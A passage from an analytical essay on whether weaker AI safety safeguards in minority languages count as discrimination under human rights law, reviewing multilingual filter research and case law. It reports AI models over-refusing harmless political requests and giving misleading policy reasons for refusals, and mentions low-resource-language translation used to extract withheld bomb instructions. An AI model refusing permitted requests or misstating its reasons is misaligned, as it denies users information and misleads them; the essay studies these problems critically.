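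Some researchers avoid collecting new data. Liang and colleagues (2026), also in the review, altered a small set of a model's parameters so that it handled harmful prompts in low-resource languages more as it did those in English. Attacks succeeded less often across eight languages, and the model lost almost no reasoning ability. If methods like this work in the largest commercial models, extending safeguards to another language would cost very little, but the evidence comes from two families of open models.

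### Translating the message first

A company can also keep its English filter unchanged and translate every message into English before checking it. Bell and colleagues tried this on social media posts and other online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English filter beat the best off-the-shelf filter that read the original. It beat filters trained on closely matching original-language data in only three of seven languages.

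The benefit was largest in languages with plenty of text and good translation. Bell and colleagues therefore warn that the method could widen disparities even though it raises performance in most languages. They also found that safety-trained models sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, which left the filter with nothing to check. Further training in translation fixed this in every case human reviewers examined, but it improved detection mainly in well-resourced languages.

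*Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LDFighter, a system that translates a question into several languages, asks the model in each, and translates the answers into English. If any answers are refusals on safety grounds, LDFighter discards the rest. It then picks the remaining answer most similar to the others and can translate it back for the user.

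LDFighter cut the rate of harmful answers to zero in GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 when it used three well-served languages. In Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 27% to about 3% at best, then rose to about 10% as Dong and colleagues added more languages. All four models are old, and the researchers used only 30 harmful questions.

One mistaken refusal blocks a harmless question, and with three languages Llama 2 wrongly refused 6.67% of such questions. With one language, a reply took 5 to 12 seconds on average, depending on the model. Each additional language adds a round of translation and a call to the model, though a company can run the languages in parallel to save time.

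Adding a language to either system costs little if a good translator for it exists, but the company must pay to translate every message. Literal translation also handles indirect expressions of despair worse than other kinds of text.

### One filter for many languages

A multilingual filter avoids translating each message. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built one that supports 100 languages after training on only 13. They sorted the languages into eight groups based on how a multilingual model represents them internally, chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and translated English safety data into those languages. The filter relies on the similarity within each group, so training in Hindi, for example, also helps with Marathi.

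The scores here are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, on a scale up to 100. The larger version scored 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven low-resource languages it had not been trained on. Training on data in the target language added little. In Assamese, a filter trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9.

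Such uniform results suggest that a company could extend a basic filter to dozens of languages at almost no cost. CREST is also small, and Bansal and Mishra say it runs over ten times faster than large filters. But its non-English scores come from machine-translated tests, so they mainly show that the filter recognises translated English. The larger version scored only 56.8 on a benchmark that reflects regional norms, and 69.8 on one designed to expose over-refusal. Sabadin and colleagues' results for romanised Hindi are a similar reason for caution.

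In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA tried to make translated data more realistic. They had an AI model replace names, festivals, foods and other cultural references in the English examples before translating them into eight languages. The process needed no human input and produced 386,661 examples, including English ones. The resulting filter scored 31% higher on multilingual tests than NVIDIA's previous one, which had been built for English.

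Most of that gain came from translation. A version trained on data that was only translated averaged 81.7, compared with 82.8 with the cultural changes and 64.2 for the old filter. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cultural changes were superficial and that the model sometimes returned a text unaltered. The filter worked about as well in languages missing from its training data, but those languages, such as Italian, Korean and Finnish, have far more text available than Twi.

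### Native speakers and the cost of one more language

Testing by native speakers can show whether the cheaper remedies work, though it does not protect anyone directly. For one Aya test set, Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and mark whether each harm was recognised worldwide or specific to a culture. Data from local speakers can also improve the filter itself. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a small filter for Singapore trained on local categories of harm and on Singlish, the local mix of English with other languages. It outperformed commercial filters across 17 benchmarks, and adding plainly translated data made it worse.

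A company has to pay native speakers separately for each language, but the amount can be modest. Suppose an evaluator uses 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages per language, following Sabadin and colleagues' estimate. A native speaker takes ten minutes to write each message, and two others take five minutes each to check it and grade the model's response. The test then takes about 133 hours per language, or about 6,700 hours for 50 languages, roughly what four full-time employees work in a year. The times per message are guesses, and a test on suicidal messages would also need clinicians and cover only that harm. But the company could reuse the messages for its next model and pay only for the grading.

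Whether cost can justify a gap depends partly on which of these expenses is involved. Extending a shared filter or machine-translating safety data costs little per added language, at least where translation is good. Testing by native speakers costs more with every language, but a large developer can afford it if it can find the testers. The most expensive item is pre-training text for a language in which little exists. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a recent Tibetan data set that covers every stage from pre-training to safety training, but building it took a dedicated project for that one language.

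## Which human rights a weaker safeguard can affect

A safeguard gap can breach Article 2 only if it affects someone's enjoyment of a right in the Declaration, no matter how little the gap would cost to close. Lawyers call such a guarantee accessory because it applies only together with another right, unlike a free-standing guarantee, which forbids discrimination even where no other right is involved.

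### Accessory and free-standing guarantees

In the 1968 *Belgian Linguistic* case, the European Court of Human Rights held that people can invoke an accessory guarantee against discrimination without first proving a violation of another right. The guarantee would be almost useless otherwise. French-speaking parents had brought the case against laws that tied the language of schooling to the region. It concerned Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which resembles Article 2 of the Declaration and also lists language. The court agreed that Article 14 has "no independent existence", but held that a measure can comply with a right taken alone and still violate it in combination with Article 14. For example, the Convention doesn't oblige states to set up courts of appeal, but a state that has them may not exclude some people without a legitimate reason.

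The court later made the link to another right easier to establish. Gerards explains in *The Right to Equal Treatment and the Prohibition of Discrimination* that the facts need only fall "within the ambit" of a right, meaning they have an objective connection with its substance. In *E.B. v. France* (2008), the French authorities had refused to let a single lesbian adopt a child. The Convention contains no right to adopt, but France allowed single people to adopt, and adoption was close enough to family life for the court to examine the refusal and find discrimination. A claim failed this test in another French case, where Travellers argued that a town's ban on parking caravans discriminated against them in their freedom of movement. The Convention grants that freedom only to people lawfully in the country, and they had no legal right to stay.

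The ambit test is a natural starting point for interpreting Article 2 of the Declaration because the clause is so similar to Article 14 of the European Convention. Under that test, a user must show that a weak safeguard has a real connection with the right to life, but need not prove that it caused a death. The European court's rulings do not bind interpreters of the Declaration, however, and the Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *The Right to Equal Protection and The Prohibition of Discrimination* describes the case law on Article 14 as complicated and inconsistent.

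Article 7 of the Declaration goes further in one respect. Its first sentence concerns only the law, making everyone equal before it and entitled to its equal protection. Its second sentence promises equal protection against discrimination "in violation of this Declaration" and against incitement to such discrimination. *Equality and Non-Discrimination in International Human Rights Law*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, points out that only the second sentence is limited to the Declaration's own rights.

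Article 26 of the ICCPR makes that promise a treaty obligation. Under it, the law "shall prohibit any discrimination" and guarantee everyone effective protection against it, including on the ground of language. The leading case is *F. H. Zwaan-de Vries v. the Netherlands* (1987), decided by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR. Zwaan-de Vries, who was unemployed, had applied for an extended benefit in Amsterdam. The city turned her down because married women, unlike married men, had to prove that they were the family's breadwinner.

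The Dutch government objected that social security belonged to the other Covenant, which at that time had no procedure for individual complaints. The Committee still found a violation. It reasoned that Article 26 does not require a state to provide social security, but a state that legislates for it must do so without discrimination. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 18* (1989) later stated more generally that Article 26 is a right in itself and prohibits discrimination, both in law and in practice, in any field that public authorities regulate.

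A law might require companies to test how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, but only in the official language. Such a law would protect speakers of other languages less, so Article 26 would apply even if no other Covenant right were involved. Where a state has no rules on chatbots, a complaint has a weaker basis, though general consumer or product safety law might be enough for the field to count as regulated. The Committee also asks states to report discrimination in practice by "private persons or bodies", so a company's conduct is relevant, although the obligation remains the state's.

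Protocol 12 to the European Convention on Human Rights similarly prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of any right set forth by national law. Gerards notes that fewer than half of the Council of Europe's members had ratified it by 2021.

### Matching failures to rights

For most complaints about safeguards, then, the user has to name a right. The main candidates are these:

| Safeguard failure | Right in the Declaration | Main treaty provisions |
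|---|---|---|
| Missing a suicidal message or a medical emergency | Life (Article 3), health and medical care (Article 25) | ICCPR Article 6; economic and social Covenant, Article 12 |
| Revealing personal data or helping someone obtain it | Privacy (Article 12) | ICCPR Article 17 |
| Letting incitement through | Equal protection against discrimination and incitement to it (Article 7) | ICCPR Articles 20 and 26 |
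| Refusing or blocking something harmless | Expression and information (Article 19) | ICCPR Article 19 |
| Poor service in general | Sharing in scientific advancement (Article 27) | Economic and social Covenant, Article 15 |

The right to life has the strongest link to safeguard quality, because a crisis response exists to keep people alive. There is still little direct evidence of a gap between languages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how urgent a crisis was changed sharply with the language of the description, while human ratings of the same scenarios stayed consistent. If an emergency service used such a model to sort messages, an injured person could wait longer than someone with the same injury who wrote in another language. Rating urgency is a different task from noticing despair in a conversation. *Large Language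 Models for Mental Health* (2026) tests whether models can detect depression and suicidal thoughts in six languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Thai. It is, by its own account, the first multilingual evaluation of leading models on mental health data.

Such tests are late partly because the data is scarce. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) notes that good clinical data is common in English but rare in many other languages, and that many regions also lack trained clinicians. People with no clinician nearby have more reason to confide in a chatbot, so weak safeguards may harm them most.

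The right to health applies less clearly to a general-purpose assistant, which is not medical care, than to an assistant deployed by a clinic or health ministry. *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) cites a World Bank report that AI tools used in fields including health gave inconsistent and sometimes dangerous answers when prompts were translated into low-resource languages.

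A weaker safeguard can clearly affect the right to privacy, but the person harmed may not speak the language of the request. For example, a model might help someone find a stranger's address. The failure becomes a language issue mainly when both people belong to the same language community, as when a man asks in Basque for the new address of a former partner who also speaks Basque. The evidence also doesn't clearly show that privacy safeguards are weaker in minority languages, since English had the lower privacy scores in the government institutes' joint test.

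Protection against incitement to discrimination has a strong basis in the texts. Article 7 of the Declaration expressly includes it, and Article 20 of the ICCPR obliges states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to such incitement. Article 20 does not list language, so it would cover hatred of a language's speakers only if that hatred were also national or racial, as it often is. The link to safeguard quality is good for a filter on a public platform, but weaker for a chatbot's reply to one person, which incites nobody else until that person publishes it.

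In Olofsson's main example, investigators from Global Witness and Foxglove found before Kenya's 2022 elections that Facebook had approved advertisements containing explicit hate speech in both English and Swahili. Because the failure occurred in both languages, it is better evidence of weak moderation than of a gap between languages. Olofsson takes it as a likely sign that safety mechanisms fail most in poorly supported languages, but acknowledges that the investigators gave no reason for the lapse.

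Over-refusal affects the freedom to express opinions and to seek and receive information. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) treats refusals as affecting this freedom. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones, even though the Board sent its requests from Australia. The Board could not establish the cause, but warned that the effect might be "censorship-by-proxy".

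The Board varied the country and wrote its questions in English, so its figures are not direct evidence about users of other languages. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a separate study by scholars at American universities that varied the language. The scholars found that American models can pick up foreign governments' influence from non-English training text that those governments have shaped.

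Refusals can also mislead. When the Board requested a flyer about Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, some models refused, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or Charles III. A Punjabi speaker who receives a plausible reason for a refusal is unlikely to suspect that the same question would get an answer in Hindi.

The seriousness of a refusal depends on what the user loses. A filter that deletes someone's post interferes with their expression, whereas a user whose chatbot declines to write a poem can still write it themselves. Refusing information can be worse than either if little else on the subject exists in the user's language, as may be true of a medical question in Odia. In a chapter on expression and information, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) says that moderation should be necessary, proportionate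 and non-discriminatory, and that language models could label a post or add context where older systems would remove it. A filter that blocks every mention of suicide in Odia because it can't distinguish a plea for help from encouragement would be disproportionate.

The right to share in scientific advancement is the hardest to tie specifically to safeguards, because almost any shortcoming in an AI product has some connection with it. If that connection were enough, a badly worded recipe in Welsh would raise the same kind of question as a missed suicidal message, and the requirement to name a right would exclude nothing. Article 27 also protects participation in cultural life, which raises a more specific concern. The US standards institute, in a passage that Wisniak quotes, warns that endangered languages may become harder to preserve if AI takes over everyday tasks in which people would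 have used them. That is a reason to support those languages well, but it concerns the whole product and only incidentally its safeguards.

### Who suffers the harm

A claim of discrimination also needs a victim who was harmed because of their language. Speakers meet this condition if the language they write in causes the safeguard to miss their messages, leaving them unprotected, or to refuse their harmless requests. The same speakers often face both problems. For example, PolyGuard missed more hate and flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in English.

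Wisniak argues most directly that such failures are discrimination. Starting from the equality clause in Article 2 of the ICCPR, Wisniak predicts that language models used as moderators will remove too much content from marginalised groups and too little that reflects dominant views. For example, a system that learned about harassment only from cases between a man and a woman may miss harassment among LGBTQIA+ people. Wisniak also cites the "curse of multilinguality", the trade-off developers face between performance in one language and in another, and argues that companies may resolve it in favour of wealthier markets. Wisniak doubts that companies can solve the problem by "debiasing" their models, because they would still decide for themselves what counts as discrimination.

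Wisniak concludes too quickly from the clear bias in training data and early tests that the difference in treatment cannot be reasonable or objective, even if the company has a legitimate purpose. Bias shows that a difference exists, but not whether it is justified. Article 2 of the ICCPR also prohibits discrimination only in relation to the Covenant's other rights, so the argument must link each safeguard failure to one of those rights. This is easy for a deleted political post but harder for a poor translation.

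Misuse through a less guarded language harms a wider range of people. Suppose an English speaker translates a request for bomb-making instructions into Javanese, gets an answer that the model would have withheld in English, and translates it back. The victims might live anywhere and speak any language. Javanese speakers are in no more danger from the bomb than anyone else, so nobody's enjoyment of a right has suffered because they speak Javanese. Governments have every reason to care about this general security problem because they must protect life, but it gives Javanese speakers no grounds to complain of unequal treatment.

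The answer changes when the victims speak the language with the weaker safeguard. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing scam messages in Kiswahili will send them to people who read Kiswahili. Olofsson cites research showing that election disinformation campaigns already target communities whose languages have the weakest moderation. In such cases, the weak safeguard helps determine who gets hurt, because the victims would have been safer if they spoke a better-protected language. That looks much more like discrimination, even though the person typing the request may be from outside their community.

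Treating all misuse as discrimination could even hurt the speakers it was supposed to help. The easiest way to stop attacks in Javanese is to refuse more requests in Javanese, which gives ordinary speakers worse access to information. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that stops every attack and wrongly blocks 5% of other messages refuses about 50 harmless messages for each attack it stops.

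### "No one has a right to a chatbot"

A company could object that the Declaration gives nobody a right to an AI assistant, and that it could lawfully have launched only in the majority language. On this view, speakers of the minority language can hardly complain that a product they were never owed is worse than the one majority-language speakers get.

Belgium made much the same argument in 1968, saying that the equality clause did not apply to "positive benefits" and "favours" that a state need not grant. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before the court did, called the duty "conditional", meaning that a state may be free not to act but must not discriminate if it does. The court likewise refused to make the clause depend on whether a right requires the state to act or only to refrain from acting. Zwaan-de Vries won on similar reasoning, and E.B. won even though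 she had no right to adopt.

These precedents apply imperfectly to AI developers. They bound states, and whether companies have comparable obligations depends on the standards for business. They also concerned people whom the rules denied a benefit, whereas minority-language users can use the AI system but receive weaker safeguards. This second difference matters less because General comment No. 18 defines discrimination to include distinctions that "impair" the enjoyment of rights on an equal footing, as well as those that nullify it.

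Another reply doesn't rely on precedent. A weak safeguard can leave users in more danger than having no assistant if they confide in it instead of turning to a person. Suppose 100 suicidal people write to the hypothetical assistant in each language, and it misses 5 in the majority language and 25 in the minority one. If two in five of those it misses would otherwise have called a friend or a helpline, the assistant leaves 2 majority-language users and 10 minority-language users worse off. Both groups may still gain overall, because the assistant directs many others to help. But that doesn't benefit the 10, and the company has exposed suicidal minority-language users to five times the risk it accepted for those who use the majority language.

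The objection does hold against a demand that the company offer a particular language at all. In the Belgian case, the court found no right to schooling in the language of one's choice. It thought such a right would be absurd, since anyone could then claim schooling in any language anywhere. By the same logic, a Basque speaker can't insist that every assistant work in Basque.

The remaining question is when a company has offered its service in a language. The hypothetical company has clearly done so in both of its languages, because it advertises in both and charges the same price. Many models, however, also answer in languages their developers never mention. A developer whose assistant replies in Sámi could reasonably say that it doesn't serve Sámi speakers if the product is new and carries a clear warning. That defence is much less reasonable once the developer knows that people regularly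 turn to the assistant in Sámi during a crisis.

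## When unequal performance counts as discrimination on grounds of language

A company that has plainly offered its assistant in a minority language may still deny that weaker safeguards in that language are discrimination. Courts and UN committees word the legal test in different ways, but someone who alleges discrimination generally has to establish four things:

1. Their situation is comparable to that of people who fare better.
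2. Someone treats them worse, or a common rule or practice leaves them worse off.
3. The difference has to do with a protected ground, such as language.
4. The difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

In practice, once the claimant has established the rest, it is usually for the defendant to come up with a justification.

Neither the Declaration nor the ICCPR defines discrimination, but the UN Human Rights Committee did so in General comment No. 18, borrowing from the treaties on racial discrimination and discrimination against women. It defined discrimination as any "distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference" based on a ground such as language that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. A difference in treatment is acceptable if its criteria are reasonable and objective and its aim is legitimate under the ICCPR.

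In *General Comment No. 20* (2009), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the other Covenant, adopted much the same definition but specified that the treatment may be "directly or indirectly" based on a protected ground. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than people in a comparable position because of a protected ground, for example by hiring teachers according to their political opinions. Indirect discrimination occurs when a law, policy or practice looks neutral but disproportionately affects a protected group. The committee's example is a school that enrols only children with birth certificates, which some children from ethnic minorities do not have. General comments do not bind states as the treaties do, but courts often consult them.

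### A gap that nobody intended

Suppose nobody at the hypothetical company decided to protect minority-language users less, but its assistant does so because it learned mostly from majority-language text. Under General comment No. 18, good intentions alone are no defence, because a harmful effect is enough. In its *General Comments and Recommendations*, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination likewise interprets its own treaty as prohibiting distinctions whose purpose or effect is to impair particular rights.

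The company has a better argument from the words "based on". It could say that its filter sorts messages by how dangerous they look, regardless of language. This may be true of the design, but the same plea for help gets a helpline number in one language and often nothing in the other. Language explains that difference even if no engineer wrote a rule about it.

Software that treats texts differently by language can still discriminate against people, because those who write to an assistant in a minority language are mostly the people who speak it. Similarly, a rule about birth certificates can be discriminatory because of who lacks them, even though on its face it concerns only documents.

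Lawyers could classify the gap as either direct or indirect discrimination. "Indirect" fits better when a company applies one filter and one threshold to everyone. The case for "direct" would be much stronger if the company had a crisis filter that worked in both languages but switched it on only for the majority language to save computing costs. The label matters little under General Comment No. 20, because both kinds of treatment are lawful if they have a reasonable and objective justification.

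The ground of language is fairly broad. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights mentions regional accent alongside language, so dialect would probably count too. Script is less certain, but a filter's weakness with romanised Hindi affects almost only Hindi speakers. The ground also protects speakers of widely spoken languages. If a model gives more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali, as Zhang and colleagues found for Grok, English speakers could in principle complain.

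Claimants still have to prove the effect. The leading authority on how they can do so is *Case of D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), which eighteen Roma children brought to the European Court of Human Rights. Between 1996 and 1999, Czech authorities had placed them in special schools for children with mental disabilities. The placement rules did not mention ethnic origin, but in 1999 a Roma child was more than 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to be placed in one of these schools, according to ESCR-Net's *Participatory implementation of D.H. case promotes inclusion of Roma children*. The court found, by 13 votes to four, indirect discrimination in the right to education.

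The court accepted that reliable and significant statistics can be enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the state must then rebut. The children did not have to prove that anyone meant to harm them. The Czech government relied on the children's psychological tests, but the court saw a danger that the tests were biased and that nobody had interpreted the results in light of the children's background. A company that offers AI safety benchmarks translated from English as proof that its filter works in Telugu is open to a similar criticism.

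The hypothetical assistant's record is less extreme, but the court set no minimum ratio in D.H., and a fivefold difference in missed suicidal messages is hard to dismiss as trivial. The reliability of the figures depends on the size of the test. Suppose the company tried 100 suicidal messages in each language, and the assistant missed 5 in one and 25 in the other. A system that worked equally well in both languages would produce a difference that large by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. If the company tried only 20 messages in each language and the assistant missed 1 and 5, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten.

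Outsiders will struggle to produce such figures, but under General Comment No. 20, the authorities "or other respondent" should bear the burden of proof when only they know the relevant facts. The same passage covers acts and omissions by private actors. This is advice to states about how their courts and equality bodies should work, so it doesn't give anyone a claim against a company. But a court that followed it could ask the company for its results in each language. A company that had never tested its crisis response in a language it advertises would then have nothing to rebut the users' evidence.

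### Whom to compare with whom

The obvious comparator is a majority-language user who sends an equivalent message. Both users pay the same price for the same product, both are at risk of suicide, and both need the same help. Developers have plenty of training data in one language and little in the other, but it makes more sense to consider that shortage as a possible justification for unequal performance than as a difference between the users' situations, as the company might argue. If the shortage made the users incomparable, a defendant could escape the test whenever equal treatment was hard to provide.

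Even if a court accepted the objection, the company would still face the rule from *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000). In 1983 a Greek court martial convicted Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, of insubordination for refusing to wear a military uniform, and he served half of a four-year sentence. In 1988 he came second out of sixty in an exam for twelve chartered accountant posts, but the board refused to appoint him because the law barred anyone with a felony conviction. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a Greek court rejected his challenge on the ground that the refusal had to do with his crime, not his religion.

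The European court found a violation because Greece had not distinguished people convicted for acting on their religious beliefs from other felons. It held that states also discriminate when, without an objective and reasonable justification, they "fail to treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different". The UN Human Rights Committee had already said that equal enjoyment of rights does not mean identical treatment in every instance.

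By analogy, a company can't defend itself simply by saying that it runs the same filter for everyone. If the two groups of users are alike, the company is giving minority-language users a worse result. If their languages make them different, it is applying a filter made for majority-language users to minority-language users. It needs a justification in either case.

English courts have read *Thlimmenos* more narrowly. In a 2026 case, Charedi Jewish children at private religious schools asked for the free meals that infants at state schools receive. The judge held that the principle applies only to people who want an exception from a general rule that catches them, whereas these children wanted a different scheme. *Delimiting Thlimmenos discrimination*, an article from the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street, criticises the ruling. It gives the example of officials with too few gloves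 for everyone, who could say either "nobody without dark hair gets gloves" or "everyone with dark hair gets gloves". The two policies are identical, but on the judge's approach a person with blond hair could challenge only the first. The article also points out that the European court has applied similar reasoning where no general rule was involved, in a case where Bulgarian authorities failed to treat a racist attack differently from an ordinary one.

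The hypothetical assistant's users could probably win this point even under the English approach, because the company applies its filter to their messages. People whose language the company has never offered are more like the Charedi children, because they are asking it to extend its service.

A company that serves thirty small languages equally badly might argue that their speakers should be compared only with one another. A similar argument divided the UN Human Rights Committee in *J.G.A. Diergaardt et al. v. Namibia* (2000). The complainants belonged to the Rehoboth Basters, an Afrikaans-speaking community of some 35,000 people. After independence in 1990, Namibia made English its only official language, although it was the mother tongue of 0.8% of the population. In 1992 a regional official told civil servants to stop using Afrikaans in official letters and telephone calls, even if they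 spoke it well.

The majority found discrimination on the ground of language. Namibia had not replied to the substance of the complaint, so the Committee gave weight to the allegation that the instruction deliberately targeted Afrikaans. The dissenters thought Afrikaans speakers had lost a privilege, not a right. In their view, the instruction put Afrikaans on the same footing as every other non-official language and singled it out only because officials were still using it. Nisuke Ando accepted that English was treated differently but considered the difference objective and reasonable, because a state may choose its official language.

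The dissenters' argument is of limited use to a company. They could compare non-official languages with one another because they thought Namibia had good reason to favour English. A developer has no official language. It serves one language best for technical and commercial reasons, and it would have to defend those reasons before it could leave speakers of that language out of the comparison.

### Users who speak both languages

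Many speakers of minority languages also speak the majority language, so the company may argue that they can get the better safeguard by using that language. Its best authority is *Dominique Guesdon v. France* (1990). Guesdon, whose mother tongue was Breton, stood trial in Rennes for defacing French road signs. He asked the court to hear him and twelve witnesses in Breton through an interpreter. The court refused because they could speak French, and when they wouldn't, it did not hear them at all. It gave him a four-month suspended sentence and a fine.

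The UN Human Rights Committee found no violation. It held that a fair trial does not entitle defendants to use the language they speak "with a maximum of ease", and that a court must supply an interpreter only if they or their witnesses have difficulty with the court's language. French law would have given Guesdon an interpreter if he had needed one, so he had suffered no discrimination. The Committee repeated this rule when it turned down a later complaint against France. In another case, a complainant objected that people whose mother tongue is French may use their own language in court, while Bretons lose that right simply because officials consider them proficient in French.

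The ruling does help the company against a user who is fluent in both languages, knows that the assistant is safer in one of them and chooses the other anyway. But few users are likely to know this, whereas Guesdon knew that the court would hear him only in French. The company has also invited people to use the minority language, which the French court never did.

The standard may be hard to meet in a crisis. The Committee asked whether Guesdon and his witnesses could address the court in "simple but adequate French". Simple French may be enough to deny painting a road sign, but despair is harder to convey in a second language, especially when the AI assistant has to infer it from hints. Someone who handles work emails comfortably in the majority language might not be able to express despair in it.

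Some users' ability to switch languages also does not help those who speak only the minority language. Suppose 60 of 100 suicidal minority-language users could write just as well in the majority language, and all of them switch. The assistant would miss the messages of 3 of those 60 and 10 of the remaining 40, or 13 in total, compared with 5 of 100 majority-language users. The overall difference would be much smaller than if nobody switched, but those who could not switch would still face a one-in-four chance of being missed.

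So the objection defeats only some individual claims, and its force depends on who uses the product. In a region where nearly everyone is fluent in both languages, a company that clearly tells users which version is safer would have a fairly strong defence.

### Possible justifications

Under the test the European Court of Human Rights set out in the Belgian Linguistic case, a difference in treatment is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim and the means are reasonably proportionate to that aim. The French text of the European Convention's equality clause rules out any distinction at all, but the court thought it would be absurd to condemn every law that treats people differently, particularly as some unequal laws only correct inequalities that already exist.

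An AI company can usually name a legitimate aim for launching in a minority language before its safeguards there are equally good, such as giving speakers a useful product sooner. The harder question is whether the extra risk to those speakers is proportionate to that aim.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts a lack of resources as an excuse for discrimination only if the state has made every effort to use all the resources at its disposal to eliminate the discrimination, "as a matter of priority". No company could run a business on that basis, but the rule is still a useful guide because it focuses on what the defendant did with the resources it had.

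#### Scarce data

Scarce data justifies some of the gap. If little text exists in a language, perhaps no developer could have built an assistant that recognised 95% of suicidal messages by the launch date, and it would be unreasonable to require one. But testing a safeguard takes only a few hundred messages, so scarcity does not excuse a company for failing to test it.

It also does not excuse a threshold that lets too many suicidal messages through. Suppose the company could raise recognition in the minority language from 75% to 90% by letting false alarms rise from 1% to 4% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, of which 100 are suicidal, the assistant would recognise 15 more and make about 3,000 more needless offers of help, or 200 for each additional suicidal message recognised. The trade seems well worth making if the offer is one line with a helpline number, but it is much less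 attractive if the assistant breaks off the conversation each time.

#### Cost

Tribunals take cost into account. In the Belgian case, the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that "administrative or financial" needs could justify a hardship, although one of its members disagreed. How much this helps a company depends on which measure it declined to pay for. A company that would not even machine-translate its safety data into a language with good machine translation would struggle to show that the saving was proportionate to the risk.

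Revenue from the language is also relevant. If 20,000 subscribers use the minority language and each pays $20 a month, they bring in $4.8 million a year. If a thorough test with native speakers and clinicians cost $100,000, it would take about 2% of that. The company's argument is much better when it comes to commissioning enough new text to improve the underlying model, which might cost more than those subscribers will ever pay.

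#### Few users

The argument from few users is partly about cost, since the fixed expenses are the same for a small group as for a large one. But a company could also argue that it protects more people by concentrating on the larger language. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people a year write to the assistant in the majority language and 10 in the minority language. Raising recognition from 95% to 96% in the majority language would reach 10 more people. Raising it from 75% to 95% in the minority language would reach only 2 more. If the company can afford just one of these projects, it would do more good by improving recognition in the majority language, even though speakers of that language are already better protected.

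This is a serious argument, and a company that really faced such a choice could probably rely on it, provided it could show that it spent the money on the other safeguard and not on advertising. The argument is also awkward because speakers of small languages would lose every such comparison, even if protecting all of them together were cheap. Rules against discrimination protect each person partly because counting total benefit favours large groups. Having few users in a language is a reason for a company to look for cheaper methods or take longer, but a weak reason for never starting.

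#### A notice that the language is unsupported

A notice can make a difference by prompting bilingual users to switch languages and warning everyone else not to rely on the assistant in an emergency. But the hypothetical company can't credibly call the minority language unsupported, because it advertises in that language. A warning that answers "may be less accurate" also doesn't alert users that the assistant might overlook a suicidal message, and a warning in English is useless to people who don't read English.

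A clear notice does not give someone who speaks only the minority language a safer version of the product. A company might argue that such users accept the risk by continuing to use it. The Czech government made a similar argument in D.H., where the parents had consented to the special schools. The court doubted that the parents had understood what they were agreeing to, and held that nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination. It did not extend this to language, so a notice may carry more weight in language cases. But a person in crisis who clicked past a warning months earlier has given fairly weak consent.

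A company that used the best data available, warned its users and kept improving the filter can therefore probably justify a recognition rate of 75% for now, though its case will weaken if the rate is still 75% in a few years. A company that never tested the filter in the minority language cannot show that it weighed the risk to users.

### Whether equality includes service in one's own language

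A sceptic might say that this analysis sets a far higher standard for language equality than international tribunals have. The parents in the Belgian case lost on five of the six questions before the court. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to education includes being taught in a national language but went no further, noting that the states that wrote the Convention had granted language rights in clear terms when they wanted to. Guesdon lost outright, and the Rehoboth Basters failed on one of their language claims because they could not show that having to use English in court had made their hearing unfair. Even under General Comment No. 20, information about public services and goods should be available in minority languages only "as far as possible".

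On this reading, equality forbids the authorities from penalising or excluding people because of their language, but it rarely requires anyone to serve people in their own language. Demanding equally good safeguards in Welsh would then mean demanding a better service in Welsh, to which nobody has a general right.

The best reply is that minority-language users are asking for equal protection within a service that the company has already chosen to offer them. Claimants have done better in cases about existing services. The Belgian parents won on only one question, by eight votes to seven according to Lexploria's *Belgian Linguistic Case* (1972). It concerned part of a 1963 law that closed French-language schools in six communes on the edge of Brussels to children whose parents lived elsewhere, but did not restrict the Dutch-language schools there in this way. In Namibia, too, officials were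 already able to answer in Afrikaans, and the Committee's remedy was to let them do so.

Legal protection for language has also been stronger where a misunderstanding is dangerous. The Belgian judgment itself mentions the European Convention's express language rights, which entitle people to learn in a language they understand why they were arrested and what charges they face, and to have a free interpreter at trial if they need one. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gave interpretation services for linguistic minorities as an example of help that might have to be permanent, alongside adjustments for people with sensory impairments in health care. Recognising that someone is suicidal has much more in common with these situations than with a choice of school or a road sign.

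The hypothetical assistant still differs in an important way from the language cases that claimants won. In Belgium and Namibia the better service already existed and the authorities withheld it, so they could end the discrimination at little expense. The company isn't withholding a better minority-language filter from the assistant's users, because it hasn't built one. *Thlimmenos* does require different treatment for people in different situations, but Greece only had to make an exception to a rule. A judge who followed these cases could well order the company to test its safeguards in both languages, switch on any protection it already has and take the cheaper steps to improve the weaker version. Ordering the company to recognise 95% of suicidal messages in both languages would extend the cases considerably.

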